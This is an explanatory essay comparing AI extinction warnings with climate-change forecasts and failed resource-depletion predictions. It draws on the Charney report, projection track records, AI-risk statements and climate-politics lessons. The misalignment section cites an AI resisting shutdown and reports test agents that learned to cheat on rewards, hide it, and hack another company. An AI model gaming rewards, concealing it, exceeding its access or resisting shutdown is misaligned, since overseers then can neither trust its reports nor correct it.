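# Climate change and resource depletion as comparisons for AI extinction risk

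## What is being compared

People often compare the claim that artificial intelligence (AI) could kill every human being with older warnings about climate change and the exhaustion of natural resources. Some make this comparison to urge governments to heed the warnings about AI. Others make it to discount those warnings, or to argue that a harm already under way should come first. The three threats differ considerably in how much of each people have observed so far.

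Climate change is gradual, and scientists measure it year by year. Burning coal, oil and gas adds heat-trapping carbon dioxide to the air. The science tying these emissions to rising temperatures is settled, the journalist Chico Harlan reports in *هل تفوّق الذكاء الاصطناعي على التغير المناخي في تهديد البشرية بالفناء؟*, published in English by The Star as *The big threat has been climate change. Now comes AI* (2026). Earlier projections of warming ran as high as 4°C above the pre-industrial level. On current policies and trends, he writes, scientists now expect about 2.6°C, still well above what governments have called tolerable. Diplomats negotiate over climate change every year, although President Trump calls it a hoax.

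Resource depletion is more a recurring forecast than a single event. Thomas Malthus argued in 1798 that population tends to outgrow the food supply. The economist William Stanley Jevons warned in 1865 that Britain would run short of cheap coal. *The Limits to Growth*, published in 1972 by a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, presented computer models in which industry and population collapse. No worldwide collapse has followed, though the models placed it in the twenty-first century.

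The claim about AI concerns machines that nobody has built yet. Those who make it expect developers to create a *superintelligence*, a system smarter than the smartest humans, and fear that people could not control it. *AI could possibly end humanity*, by the New York Times reporters Broad and Metz, lists several ways such a system might cause extinction, including starting a nuclear war, releasing a bioweapon, or hoarding the world's resources until people starved. Climate scientists can project from temperature records, but nobody has a record of superintelligences, so people argue from cases they think similar, and climate change and resource depletion are two of the most familiar.

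### The terms

*Extinction* means the death of every human being. A plague that killed 99 people in every 100 would leave some 80 million alive, so it would instead be a *global catastrophe*, a worldwide disaster, perhaps with billions of deaths, from which humanity could recover. Nuclear war may also fall into this second category. *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, written for Breakthrough Journal by two longtime critics of environmental alarm, recounts a 2025 study from the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. The RAND researchers ruled out extinction by nuclear war because the world has too few working warheads. Hundreds of millions of people might still die, perhaps billions.

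An *existential catastrophe* is extinction or any other permanent loss of humanity's long-term potential, such as a worldwide tyranny that no later generation could overthrow. Sebastian Benthall (2026) doubts that the wider category is helpful. In *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, whose title he took from another writer's phrase, he asks what could be similarly bad.

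Journalists often swap these terms, which makes the numbers they cite misleading. Broad and Metz ask how scientists rate the risk of a pandemic that would wipe out most human life, and answer with an estimate of one in 30 over a century from Toby Ord, an Oxford researcher. But Ord's figure is for existential catastrophe, which excludes a pandemic that killed most people but left the rest to rebuild.

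*Misalignment* is an AI system's pursuit of ends that its makers or users did not intend. Business Today's *Could AI really kill us all?* gives the example of a system that tries to stop people from switching it off because shutdown would interfere with its task. In a real case in July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing hacked into another AI company, Hugging Face. According to Breakthrough Journal, cheating that nobody caught had earned rewards during training, so the agents learned both to cheat and to cover it up.

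The same two writers call the concept of misalignment incoherent because people apply it both to a model that obeys a request for a bioweapon and to one that disobeys its instructions. This is a fair complaint about loose usage, but specifying whose intentions the system has violated mostly answers it. A model that helps a terrorist does what its user wants but violates its developer's intentions. The definition doesn't require the system to be conscious or to dislike anyone.

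*p(doom)*, with p for probability, is a person's stated probability that AI will cause extinction or a comparable disaster. A figure such as "10%" needs a time period to be usable, as in "10% by 2036", and often the outcome is vague as well. In *Our house is on fire*, Bibek Bhattacharya and Sayantan Bera, who write a climate newsletter for the Indian newspaper Mint, report a 10–25% chance that AI could destabilise civilisation "and even end all human life" in about a decade. They give one range for two very different events.

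The remaining terms concern method. Suppose a family wants to know how long a new kitchen will take. Ten neighbours have had new kitchens fitted, and eight of those projects ran more than a month late. The ten kitchens are the *comparison class* (statisticians say reference class), the group of past or present cases against which someone judges a new claim. Eight in ten is the *base rate*, how often the outcome occurs within that class. If the family bases its estimate on the neighbours' record, it takes the *outside view*. If it instead adds up the days the builder needs for each task, it judges the case by its own details and causes, which is the *inside view*.

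It isn't obvious which cases belong in the reference class for AI extinction risk. If the class is confident predictions that humanity is about to die out, none has come true so far, so the base rate is zero. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, suggested a very different class in an AFP article that Prothom Alo ran as *Doomsday tech*. He said that chimpanzees probably could not give all the right answers if asked how humans might wipe them out. If the class is animals that share a planet with a cleverer species, the base rate of extinction is much higher.

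### Three uses of the comparison

People put the comparison to three uses, and they often slide from one to another without noticing.

Some writers use these comparisons as evidence about how likely an AI catastrophe is. In The American Conservative's *Will AI Kill Us All?*, the writer recalls hiding under a school desk in nuclear drills, then hearing about nuclear winter, then about a climate collapse that was always ten or twenty years off. He concludes that he should be "a little skeptical" of the latest warning. Writers in Breakthrough Journal draw a similar lesson from their years with the environmental movement, where they found that new risks usually resemble old ones more than people admit. The same kind of argument can also support concern about AI, since someone who thinks climate scientists warned early and were right has a reason to listen to AI researchers now.

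The comparison also serves as a ranking of what deserves attention, and here probability is only part of the matter. Benthall sets out a standard formula from risk analysis:

R = H × E × V

R is the risk, and H is the probability of the hazard. E, the exposure, is the value of whatever the hazard could affect, and V is how vulnerable that thing is. Past false alarms bear mainly on H. Ranking threats requires the product of H, E and V, along with some idea of what people can do about each threat. So a person may think an AI catastrophe much less likely than severe warming and still rank it first, because E includes every human life. The mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) calculates in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* that if mathematicians could cut the probability of extinction by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved would exceed eight million. Another person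 may think AI the deadlier threat and still put climate first, reasoning that solar panels exist and a method for controlling superintelligence does not.

Rankings also go wrong when people rank different things. Harlan quotes Ord, who considers AI the greater risk among things that could end humanity, and Leah Stokes, a professor of environmental policy, who answers that climate change is already killing people. Both can be right, because Ord is talking about extinction and Stokes is talking about present harm from heatwaves.

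Finally, some people use the comparison to understand how the public and governments react to warnings. James Hammitt, who directs the Harvard Center for Risk Analysis, told Broad and Metz that people tolerate the risks they are used to and fear new ones. In *Existential Risks in an Age of Science* (2026), the philosopher Eric Schliesser argues that climate activists have failed so far largely because people disagree about who should pay and what sort of society they want. He finds those who worry about AI oddly incurious about that failure. His argument does not depend on how likely an AI catastrophe is.

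It is therefore a mistake to use people's reactions to a risk as evidence of its odds. In Hammitt's example, people think flying is more dangerous than driving, and analysts know this is wrong because they have accident figures for both. Without such figures, knowing that people overreact to novelty isn't enough to tell whether they are overreacting this time. The American Conservative's writer makes a different mistake. He first cites failed predictions as grounds for doubt, then asks a chatbot how AI might cause extinction and finds some of its scenarios "far more likely than car emissions to end our civilization". By then he is ranking threats without considering the failed predictions.

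### From the 2023 statement to the warnings of 2026

The comparison with climate change made headlines in May 2023, when Geoffrey Hinton, whose work underlies much of modern AI, said in an interview that AI might be the more urgent threat (Reuters, *AI pioneer says its threat to world may be 'more urgent'*, 2023). He had just left Google's parent company, Alphabet, so that he could speak freely. PetaPixel's *Expert Says AI May Pose More Urgent Threat Than Climate Change* (2023) quotes him as saying that he "wouldn't like to devalue climate change", which he also called a huge risk.

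On 30 May, the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement. Its signatories held that keeping AI from wiping out humanity should be "a global priority", alongside other large-scale risks "such as pandemics and nuclear war" (Center for AI Safety, *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, 2023). They included Hinton and the heads of three leading AI companies, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. On the statement's web page, *Statement on AI Risk*, the organisers explained that people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks and that a short text might help.

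The sentence does not mention climate change. The omission doesn't show much, since "such as" allows for other risks and climate scientists were among those who signed. The two examples it gives, pandemics and nuclear war, did suit the organisers' case. Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, said in the press release that the public had not been thinking about pandemics before COVID-19, and that the world had cooperated successfully to reduce the risk of nuclear war. Climate negotiations would have been a more awkward precedent for cooperation, though it is only a guess that the drafters had this in mind.

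Critics noticed the omission of climate change the same day. In *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) pointed out that catastrophic climate change had "very likely already begun" and asked whether extinction from AI was equally pressing. They suspected that most signatories did not think so, and that the signatories themselves believed runaway AI was some way off and would take a significant scientific advance. *Today's AI Threat*, a commentary from Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation, objects instead to the comparison with nuclear war, which it says encourages all-or-nothing thinking. It proposes nuclear winter as a better model, with harm that spreads uncertainly through connected global systems. In that respect, nuclear winter is closer to climate change than to a missile strike.

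The argument regained prominence in September 2026. Jacob Coxon, aged 27, resigned from Anthropic on the 8th, after three years there and at OpenAI working on pretraining, the first and largest stage in building a language model. Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* reproduces posts in which he wrote that AI's own builders "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone before the decade ends, and that "No other human activity poses this level of danger." Since burning fossil fuels is a human activity, Coxon implicitly ranked AI as more dangerous than climate change.

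Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic (work on getting AI systems to pursue the ends people intend), publicly backed him. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* reports that Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans at ">10% within the next decade". He also said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence.

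Both men added a qualification that was missing from much of the alarm. Hubinger wrote that he thought the risk from present models was low. He was worried about superintelligence arising from *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems build better AI systems, and he said this was happening faster than Anthropic had expected. International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits* quotes Coxon telling CNN that "right now there's no risk of extinction". The claim was still about future machines, as it had been in 2023, but some insiders now expected them sooner. That bears directly on the assumption of Lazar and colleagues that runaway AI was a distant prospect.

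Within days, newspapers were comparing AI with climate change and arguing over which deserved more fear. Schliesser remarked that the two fears were held by "two almost completely distinct groups" of scientifically literate people, who hardly talked to each other. Some people do move from one group to the other. Gowers, for example, wrote in October that climate change had until recently been his "anxiety of choice", and that he had been avoiding the arguments about AI partly because he feared what they might oblige him to do.

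### Whether the probability is low

People on several sides describe AI extinction as a "low-probability, high-impact" risk. That label fits an asteroid strike, since NASA, according to Broad and Metz, puts the chance this century of an impact that would endanger human existence at essentially zero. It does not fit Hubinger's estimate for AI. Ord's estimate of one in 30 for pandemics covers a hundred years, or about a third of one percent per decade if spread evenly. Hubinger's figure is about thirty times that, for a narrower outcome. Gowers mentions that 30% within five years is "not an extreme position" in some circles.

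Many researchers reject such numbers. Oren Etzioni, the founding chief executive of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, told Broad and Metz that "we are very far away" and that he would worry far more about a virus escaping from a laboratory. Hussein Abbass, a computing professor in Canberra, called the percentages "absolutely unscientific" in AFP's article for Prothom Alo. Abbass is right that nobody derived them from a count of past cases, but the same is true of a confident figure near zero. Hubinger introduced his estimate with "I personally think", and it is the judgement of someone who knows the technology well and works for a company that sells it.

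The label matters because it changes the argument for acting on AI. If the chance of extinction is one in a million, the argument depends on multiplying a tiny probability by an enormous loss, and many people distrust that kind of calculation. If the chance is one in ten within a decade, the argument doesn't need that calculation, since most governments would act on far smaller odds of losing a single city.

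## The case for treating AI warnings like early climate warnings

Climate change is the best-known case in which scientists warned of a danger early and turned out to be right. People who want governments to act on AI have built an argument on it:

1. Climate scientists foresaw global warming before anyone could see its harm.
2. Governments waited for clearer signs, and the delay proved costly.
3. AI specialists are now warning of a catastrophe before anyone can see its harm.
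4. So governments should act on the AI warnings without waiting for clearer signs.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, told the Guardian that the world took too long to coordinate a response to climate change and "can't afford the same delay with AI". His remark appears in *Indicator Extreme Risk Transparency Engagement* (2025), a record by the non-profit Future of Life Institute of how openly AI companies discuss extreme risks.

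The claims about climate are the easier ones to check, because the early forecasts are now old enough to compare with thermometer readings.

### What scientists knew in 1979

In 1979 the White House's science office asked the US National Academy of Sciences how far it could trust predictions of warming. Nine scientists, led by the meteorologist Jule Charney, met for five days that July at Woods Hole in Massachusetts. Their report, *Carbon Dioxide and Climate* (1979), estimated how much the Earth would eventually warm if the carbon dioxide in the air doubled, without predicting how much fuel people would burn. Scientists call this amount of warming the *climate sensitivity*.

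The 1979 Charney report estimated that doubling atmospheric carbon dioxide would trap about 4 extra watts per square metre. Its panel trusted that figure to within 25% because physicists had tested the methods behind it in laboratories and against satellite data. Warmer air also holds more moisture, which traps still more heat. The panel looked for anything that might cancel the warming, such as an increase in low cloud, and found nothing strong enough. It estimated that the doubling would warm the planet by about 3°C, give or take 1.5°C.

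In the 1970s, according to the National Academies' *Building the Foundation of Climate Science* (2025), temperature readings going back to the 1880s did not yet show a definitive warming trend, and scientists had done little to check their models against observations. But they had measured the cause of the warming, carbon dioxide, which rose from about 314 parts per million in 1958 to about 334 in 1979.

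Verner Suomi, who chaired the Academy's climate board, also warned in the foreword to the Charney group's report that "a wait-and-see policy may mean waiting until it is too late." Charney's group explained that the oceans soak up heat and could delay the warming by several decades. By the time people noticed a change in the climate, they might already have put enough carbon dioxide into the air to make considerable change inevitable. Carbon dioxide levels would then take centuries to fall.

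The group's own figures are the best support for the claim that delay did harm, because they don't depend on hindsight. If fossil fuel use kept growing by 4% a year, atmospheric carbon dioxide would double by about 2030. Growth of 2% would delay the doubling by 15 to 20 years, and constant use would delay it until well into the twenty-second century. The financial cost of the delay is harder to estimate, since it depends on how cheaply countries could have cut fossil fuel use with 1979 technology.

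In 2001 the Academies still could not rule out that natural variability explained a significant part of recent warming. They did not state plainly that humans had caused most of it until 2010. A government that required that level of certainty before acting would have waited 31 years after the 1979 Charney report. On the fortieth anniversary of the Woods Hole meeting, the World Economic Forum published *Scientists predicted climate change 40 years ago* (2019), whose full title also asks why nobody acted sooner.

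### How the early projections fared

One good forecast might be luck, so Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, in *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (2020), checked 17 projections published between 1970 and 2001. They searched for every early paper that gave both future temperatures and future carbon dioxide levels. They then added the main projections from the first three reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations' climate science body. This way, they weren't just picking the projections that had come true.

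A climate projection combines a guess about what people will emit with a calculation of how temperature will respond. A scientist can get the physics right and the emissions wrong, so Hausfather and colleagues ran two tests. The first compared projected with observed warming over the same years, ending no later than 2017. A projection passed if the difference could have been zero, given the uncertainties. Ten of the 17 projections passed, four had projected too much warming, and three had projected too little.

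For the other test, they measured how much warming went with each unit of *forcing*, the extra heat that human activity traps:

implied TCR = F₂ₓ × ΔT / ΔF

ΔT is the warming and ΔF is the change in forcing over the same period. F₂ₓ is the forcing from doubled carbon dioxide, set here at 3.7 watts per square metre. TCR, the transient climate response, is roughly the warming reached by the time carbon dioxide has doubled, before the oceans have fully warmed in response. On this measure, 14 of the 17 projections agreed with observations.

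The best-known forecast, which the NASA scientist James Hansen presented to the US Congress in 1988, shows why the two tests differ. The scenario he thought most plausible overestimated warming by about 54%. Much of the error came from expecting more methane and halocarbons (industrial gases once common in refrigerators) than people went on to emit. His temperature projections were consistent with what happened, given the forcing he assumed.

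Correcting for emissions is fair to the modellers, but someone planning sea walls in 1988 needed to know the actual temperature, and without that correction the record of 10 out of 17 is good but not outstanding. Several models from the 1970s also owed some of their accuracy to errors that cancelled out. They ignored the time that oceans take to warm, which made them predict too much warming, and they left out gases other than carbon dioxide, which made them predict too little. RealClimate (2019), a blog by climate scientists, acknowledged that real uncertainty about climate sensitivity remained despite this success.

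All the same, Hausfather and colleagues found no systematic tendency to exaggerate. The modellers of the 1970s projected warming when people thought the world had been cooling for decades, so they could not have done it by extending a trend line. Their successful use of theory is the part of the record that people who fear AI need most.

Exxon's own scientists had reason to hope for a different answer, but they found much the same. Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, in *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (2023), reviewed 32 internal company documents and 72 scientific papers by the company's staff. These contained 16 temperature projections from between 1977 and 2003, 12 of them from models that company scientists had built or run. Between 63% and 83% of the projections were accurate, depending on the test and on how related projections are counted. On average they implied 0.20°C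 of warming per decade, which matches the 0.19°C from academic and government models within the margin of error. Exxon's scientists also expected human-caused warming to become detectable in 2000, give or take five years, and the IPCC announced its detection in 1995.

Two of these three authors have given expert input to lawsuits against oil companies. In the Potsdam Institute's *New study in 'Science' puts a number on what Exxon knew* (2023), Supran called the study a "nail-in-the-coffin" for Exxon's claims of innocence. This is a reason to read their account of Exxon's motives with some care, but anyone can compare an Exxon graph from 1982 with the temperature record. Exxon's research was not a fully independent check on academic research, because company scientists usually built their models with academic co-authors.

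The historical half of the argument holds up well, but it is a single case, and people cite it because it came true. Other specialists with computer models forecast collapses from resource exhaustion that have not happened. Charney's group also calculated a physical quantity that others could check, and AI researchers have no equivalent. Later climate scientists could compare the forecast with measured warming, in tenths of a degree per decade. Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% can't be checked this way. If humanity is alive and well in 2036, that will be consistent with both his estimate and an estimate of one in a million.

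### Whether AI sceptics resemble climate deniers

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, began writing about "AI risk deniers" in 2015. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Yampolskiy, 2021) adapts definitions of climate denial to define AI risk denial as unwarranted doubt that contradicts the scientific consensus on the subject. He argues that climate denial dangerously delayed government action, and that denial of AI risk could do the same.

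Yampolskiy sees similarities between AI risk skeptics and climate skeptics, both in who they are and why they doubt. Some comment from outside the field, as business executives might comment on cancer treatment. Others have money at stake. Tobacco companies assured the public that cigarettes were safe, oil companies rejected concerns about warming "despite knowing better", and Yampolskiy thinks people who build AI for a living face the same temptation. He also borrows a psychological explanation from Seth Baum, who studies catastrophic risks. Some people may reject the idea of a machine that outdoes them at everything only because such a machine would hurt their self-worth.

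All this concerns motives, and people with bad motives can be correct. The main trouble with the parallel is the evidence. Somebody who denies global warming today has to explain away an enormous body of measurements, including temperature records that several research groups keep separately. Somebody who doubts that AI will cause extinction is rejecting an argument about machines that don't exist yet. Sasha Luccioni made a similar point in Vice's *AI CEOs Say AI Poses Risk of Extinction* in 2023, when she called the danger "very hypothetical" and said it was misleading to put it on a level with climate change. (She was then climate lead at Hugging Face, the company that OpenAI's agents would attack three years later.)

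Yampolskiy largely concedes this. He reserves "denial" for people who dismiss the risks of existing systems. For future superintelligent systems he accepts the word "skepticism", because the evidence is weaker and the systems can't be tested until someone builds them. The extinction claim is about those future systems, so by his own definition, doubting it is not denial.

His appeal to consensus also has a problem, because the consensus he means is mainly among AI safety researchers, many of whom presumably chose the field because they were already worried. In 2009 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence convened a wider panel of AI experts, who were sceptical overall about runaway self-improvement and large-scale loss of control. Unlike Charney's panel, this one did not back the warning put to it, although many more AI specialists are worried now. Yampolskiy answers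 the objection that most AI researchers are unconcerned by saying that nobody gets to vote on the truth. He is right, but it follows that disagreeing with a consensus can't be what makes someone a denier.

A defender of the parallel could say that today's AI sceptics should be compared with climate sceptics in 1979, who had no definitive warming trend to look at either and were wrong. I think this argument is better, but it means dropping the accusation of denial. A scientist who doubted Charney's estimate in 1979 was making an ordinary scientific judgement, and nobody today would call that denial. Even then, sceptics had to reckon with measured carbon dioxide and laboratory physics. AI researchers can measure how fast systems are improving and study incidents such as the Hugging Face attack, but they have no comparable theory for predicting how much harm a given level of ability would cause.

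### A danger that might move faster

Yampolskiy also thinks AI could leave less time to respond than climate change does. He compares global warming, at a few degrees over a century, to a *soft takeoff*, in which AI goes from roughly human ability to superintelligence over years. In a *hard takeoff*, this would happen very quickly, which he compares to a rise of 100 degrees in a week.

The 100-degree figure is an illustration, not an estimate. Yampolskiy calls a hard takeoff likely, but says in the next sentence that nobody knows how fast the change would be. If the change took years, governments would have some chance to see trouble and respond.

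Speed matters so much because action against a superintelligence that had already escaped control might achieve nothing, whereas a country that cuts its emissions twenty years late still reduces later warming. Schliesser describes a related difficulty, which he calls "Humphreys opacity", where the person responsible for a process cannot follow its steps in time to use what they show. He argues that if AI systems design their own successors, people would be unable to catch the threat as it formed. Waiting for visible harm would then be an even worse policy than it was for the climate.

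But a fast danger also leaves less time to gather evidence. Climate scientists had three decades between Charney's estimate and the Academies' firm conclusion of 2010, and many governments still held back from acting. Anyone who believes in a hard takeoff is asking governments to act sooner than they did on climate, and on weaker evidence. That may be right if the probability is close to Hubinger's estimate, but the climate record gives little reason to expect governments to do it.

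### Oil companies denied the danger and AI companies announce it

History has differed from the pattern Yampolskiy expected in one respect. Exxon's public affairs strategy, according to a 1988 company memo, was to "emphasize the uncertainty" in the science, which its own scientists had not done. Supran and colleagues calculate that the company's projections had an uncertainty of about 21% either way, close to the 16% that academics reported, and that this range excluded zero human-caused warming. Yet in 1999 the chief executive, Lee Raymond, dismissed climate projections as resting on unproven models or "sheer speculation". His successor, Rex Tillerson, said in 2015 that the models were not good enough to distinguish the effects of 600 parts per million of carbon dioxide from those of 450. An Exxon projection from 1982 had put the difference at 1.3°C.

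The heads of the leading AI companies signed the extinction statement in 2023. Capital Brief's *AI leaders can't sell doom and expect applause* stresses that they voluntarily listed their own product alongside nuclear war. Journalists and researchers had to search the oil industry's files to find what it privately knew about climate change, whereas people who worry about AI can quote the chief executives.

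It is less clear how much weight those statements deserve as evidence. Exxon's internal forecasts are convincing partly because the company stood to lose from them. An AI company that calls its product dangerously powerful may lose public trust, but it may also impress investors. Cal Newport argues in *Dear AI Companies* that if the companies believe their warnings, they should stop at once and do all they can to stop their rivals, and that otherwise they are frightening millions of people for money. The companies usually reply that somebody will build the technology anyway and that they would do it more carefully. Newport thinks they are only pretending to be reluctant stewards of something inevitable.

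He may be right about the ethics, but that doesn't settle whether the warnings are true. An executive who says that AI could kill everyone and keeps building it might be a hypocrite but could still be well informed about the risk.

The contrast with oil companies is also imperfect. In a resignation post quoted in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), Coxon claims that many executives and senior researchers tone down their language for the press and express fear in private. If so, they are doing a mild version of what Exxon did, because their private views are more alarming than their public statements. However, this is one former employee's account, and no released files confirm it. The Future of Life Institute found that Google DeepMind's corporate communications rarely mention extreme risks, although Hassabis often discusses them in interviews, unlike the leaders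 of DeepMind's parent company, Google.

Many people had also missed the public warnings. More than three years after the extinction statement, Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) described an online panic as millions of people discovered that AI researchers routinely calculate the odds of human extinction. Coxon's post had drawn over 110 million views by then.

AI companies have so far been able to warn publicly of the danger of their work without slowing down, whereas an oil company had to hide the danger to keep drilling. In the discussion under *Scott Alexander reacts to OpenAI's latest post*, a former climate activist who once organised a protest outside Exxon's offices complains that the front-runners in the race to build advanced AI are all "AI Safety companies". The commenter adds that ChatGPT drew billions into the field from people who would never have looked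 at it otherwise.

### Lessons from climate politics

Some writers use the comparison mainly to avoid repeating mistakes. In the summer of 2026, a climate advocate read up on AI safety and found the debates familiar. Her *Notes from the other existential risk* sets out five lessons, drawn from her work experience rather than systematic study. Some apply to AI better than others.

She thinks climate campaigners invented a single point of disaster at 1.5°C of warming, although scientists had described many separate thresholds, some of which would take a decade to play out and others thousands of years. When 2024 became the first full year above 1.5°C, campaigners had to explain that their cause was not lost. She suspects that people arguing about the arrival date of artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system with roughly human abilities in all areas) are making the same mistake. They would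 do better to look for preparations that make sense whoever is right.

Her advice works if AI becomes dangerous gradually. Dahlgren, in *Is AI safety the new climate change?*, notes that both debates centre on a point of no return, which for AI is the start of recursive self-improvement. If a hard takeoff is possible, there is a cliff, though nobody can say where it is.

Climate campaigners also neglected adaptation, because preparing for warming looked like giving up on preventing it. Al Gore called faith in adaptation a kind of laziness in 1992, but had changed his mind by 2008. The advocate sees the same reluctance among people who work on AI, and cites researchers at GovAI, a research organisation, who want societies to prepare for advanced AI as well as trying to control who builds it, which gets harder as the number of builders grows. Preparing in this way is sensible for cyberattacks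 and lost jobs. It helps less with extinction, because no one would be left to adapt afterwards, although defences against engineered diseases would help whether a person or a machine released them.

She says the climate movement was mostly wrong about China. Many campaigners dismissed the country as an obstacle after it refused binding targets and helped to derail the Copenhagen summit. China now makes over 80% of the world's solar panels and installs more renewable capacity than all other countries combined, though it is still the largest emitter. She warns against casting it as a permanent enemy on AI, and suspects that talk of an arms race benefits American companies that want to avoid regulation. The solar example may make her case look slightly stronger than it is, because China could profit from selling solar panels, and it isn't obvious that it could profit from restraint in building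 AI.

Her complaint about facts and fear also fits climate campaigns. For years, climate advocates offered better graphs, the statistic that 97% of scientists agree, and repeated warnings of disaster. Many people responded with denial or helplessness. She says AI campaigners now lead with bioweapons and coups while the public worries about other things. In an Anthropic survey about AI, 64% of respondents named job loss as a concern and 27% named rogue AI, which came last. At a recent United Nations meeting on AI, the loudest applause went to a call for action on AI's effects on children.

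Campaigners whose main fear is extinction would probably gain more supporters by talking about jobs and children, but they might then win laws that address only those issues. A rule that protects teenagers from chatbots doesn't stop a company from training a superintelligence, so the campaigners would still have to argue at some point that AI could cause extinction.

The last lesson is that crises bring about less change than activists hope. Hurricane Sandy in 2012 and Pakistan's floods in 2022 did not lead to change anywhere near the scale of the problem. She follows the writer Roman Krznaric, who argues that rapid change takes a crisis, a disruptive movement and a set of ideas ready to use, all at once. After the Hugging Face attack, she saw the usual shock, then reassurance that it was only a test with the guardrails off, and then a shift to other news. She thinks AI policy has plenty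 of ideas but lacks a broad movement.

She acknowledges three differences between climate change and AI. Billions of people emit carbon dioxide, whereas only a handful of companies and a dozen or two governments matter for AI, "at least for now", as she says. That might make AI the easier problem, but it is hard to reconcile with her argument for adaptation, which assumes that the number of builders is growing. She also points out that AI's promised benefits, such as curing cancer, make restraint harder to argue for. Fossil fuels came with no such promises, but they did heat homes and power factories, and people were very reluctant to give them up. Finally, climate scientists had years to build a consensus that reassured policymakers, and AI safety advocates may not have that long.

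Schliesser doubts that people who fear AI will learn much from any of this. They talk of aligning machines with human aims, but he blames the climate movement's failure on disagreements among humans, which are a different kind of misalignment, so in the AI debate "a pun is masquerading as an argument". Researchers who want AI to follow our aims still have to say whose aims, which raises the disputes that have held up climate policy. He contrasts both problems with an eighteenth-century fear that the solar system might be unstable. Mathematicians who studied that question developed valuable new techniques and found the planets steadier than people had feared. He thinks no likely discovery will settle climate change or AI in this way, so they have to be settled through politics.

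This objection is stronger when it concerns the kind of society an AI system should help build than when it concerns extinction itself, because most people want to avoid dying, even if they agree on little else. They could still disagree about who should stop building AI, who would bear the loss, and how much risk is acceptable, much as they do over emissions.

Dahlgren also thinks that political will is the bottleneck, but for a more optimistic reason. She quotes Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, who used to think that solving misalignment needed a brilliant new insight and now thinks that about 40 fairly easy measures would probably remove much of the problem. If he is right, AI closely resembles climate change, in that the remedies are known but nobody is willing to carry them out. Hubinger's admission that Anthropic has no plan for aligning superintelligence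 weakens the comparison, because climate campaigners already know which technologies they want people to build.

### Whether the comparison imports partisanship

Even a sound comparison might be unwise to make in public, because climate change divides voters by party, especially in the United States. Listeners who distrust climate scientists are likely to distrust AI researchers too if they hear that AI is the new climate change. Yampolskiy likens AI sceptics to climate deniers, but in the same paper he passes on Baum's advice that people correcting misinformation about superintelligence should avoid close association with polarising ideas.

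Schliesser says that in many societies people associate worry about the climate with the centre-left and worry about AI with the libertarian right, though he doesn't think these associations are fixed yet. Comparing AI to climate change could therefore put off people on both the left and the right. Conservatives may take it as another environmental scare, and some on the left as an attempt to change the subject from warming.

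Part of the political divide over climate may come from the fossil fuel industry's conduct. Supran and colleagues cite Senator James Inhofe, who argued in 2003 that the science was far from settled and pointed to a supposed scare about global cooling in the 1970s. Exxon's Lee Raymond had used the same argument six years earlier. Inhofe received $2.3 million in campaign contributions from oil and gas interests over his career. The leading AI companies, by contrast, have put the warning in writing themselves, so a politician who dismisses it must contradict them as well as the activists.

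This objection is about how to persuade people, not whether AI is dangerous. It helps explain why a campaigner might prefer other examples. The 2023 statement used pandemics and nuclear war, although pandemics have also involved party politics since COVID-19.

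## The case for discounting AI warnings after failed forecasts of resource exhaustion

Forecasters who warned that the world would run out of food, coal or metals have a far worse record than those who warned of global warming. Many of them were capable and had good data and models that looked sensible. Some people who doubt that AI will cause extinction conclude that an argument for catastrophe can look sound and still omit whatever will prevent it, and they suspect that the argument about superintelligence does the same. How far they are right depends on what the earlier forecasters missed and whether anything similar would protect people from AI.

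### Forecasts from Malthus to peak oil

Malthus thought in 1798 that attempts to grow more food would only continue the cycle of famine and poverty, because population would catch up. Farmers proved him wrong by raising yields faster than population grew. English farmers now get about ten times as much food from the same land as they did four centuries ago, according to Our World in Data (2025), and average yields worldwide have tripled in the last six decades.

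In *The Coal Question* (1865), Jevons argued that Britain would lose its industrial lead as its cheap coal ran out. He considered petroleum as a substitute but thought the supply too small and uncertain. British coal output peaked in 1913, and oil and gas later replaced coal for many uses. Jevons was largely right about the mines but didn't foresee how far people would switch to other fuels.

The Stanford biologist Paul Ehrlich and his wife Anne were less cautious in *The Population Bomb* (1968), which opened by declaring that "the battle to feed all of humanity is over" and predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve. Down To Earth's 2026 obituary, *Paul Ehrlich, often called alarmist for dire warnings about human harms*, recounts that the book treated India as doomed. Ehrlich also said that if he were a gambler, he would take even money that England would not exist in the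 year 2000. That is a probability of 50%, and like most p(doom) figures it came from personal judgement. Famines did kill people in the following decades, but far fewer than he expected, and high-yielding wheat and rice greatly increased India's harvests.

Oil is a more instructive case because the forecast seemed to succeed. In 1956 the Shell geologist M. King Hubbert published *Nuclear Energy and the Fossil Fuels*, which Net Zero 2050's *Limits to Growth Update* counts among the seminal works on limits. Hubbert reasoned that output from a finite stock of oil rises, peaks and declines, and expected American production to peak between about 1965 and 1970. It peaked in 1970 and fell for most of the next four decades. Writers who warned in the 2000s that world production was about to peak often cited his success. Then drilling companies learned to extract oil from shale, and in 2018 American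 output passed its old record.

### How World3 produces a collapse

Of the forecasts in this record, *The Limits to Growth* (1972) most resembles modern forecasting, because its conclusions came from a computer model, World3. The model tracks population, births, deaths, industry, food, health and education services, pollution and non-renewable resources such as oil and metals. Each quantity affects the others, often after a delay.

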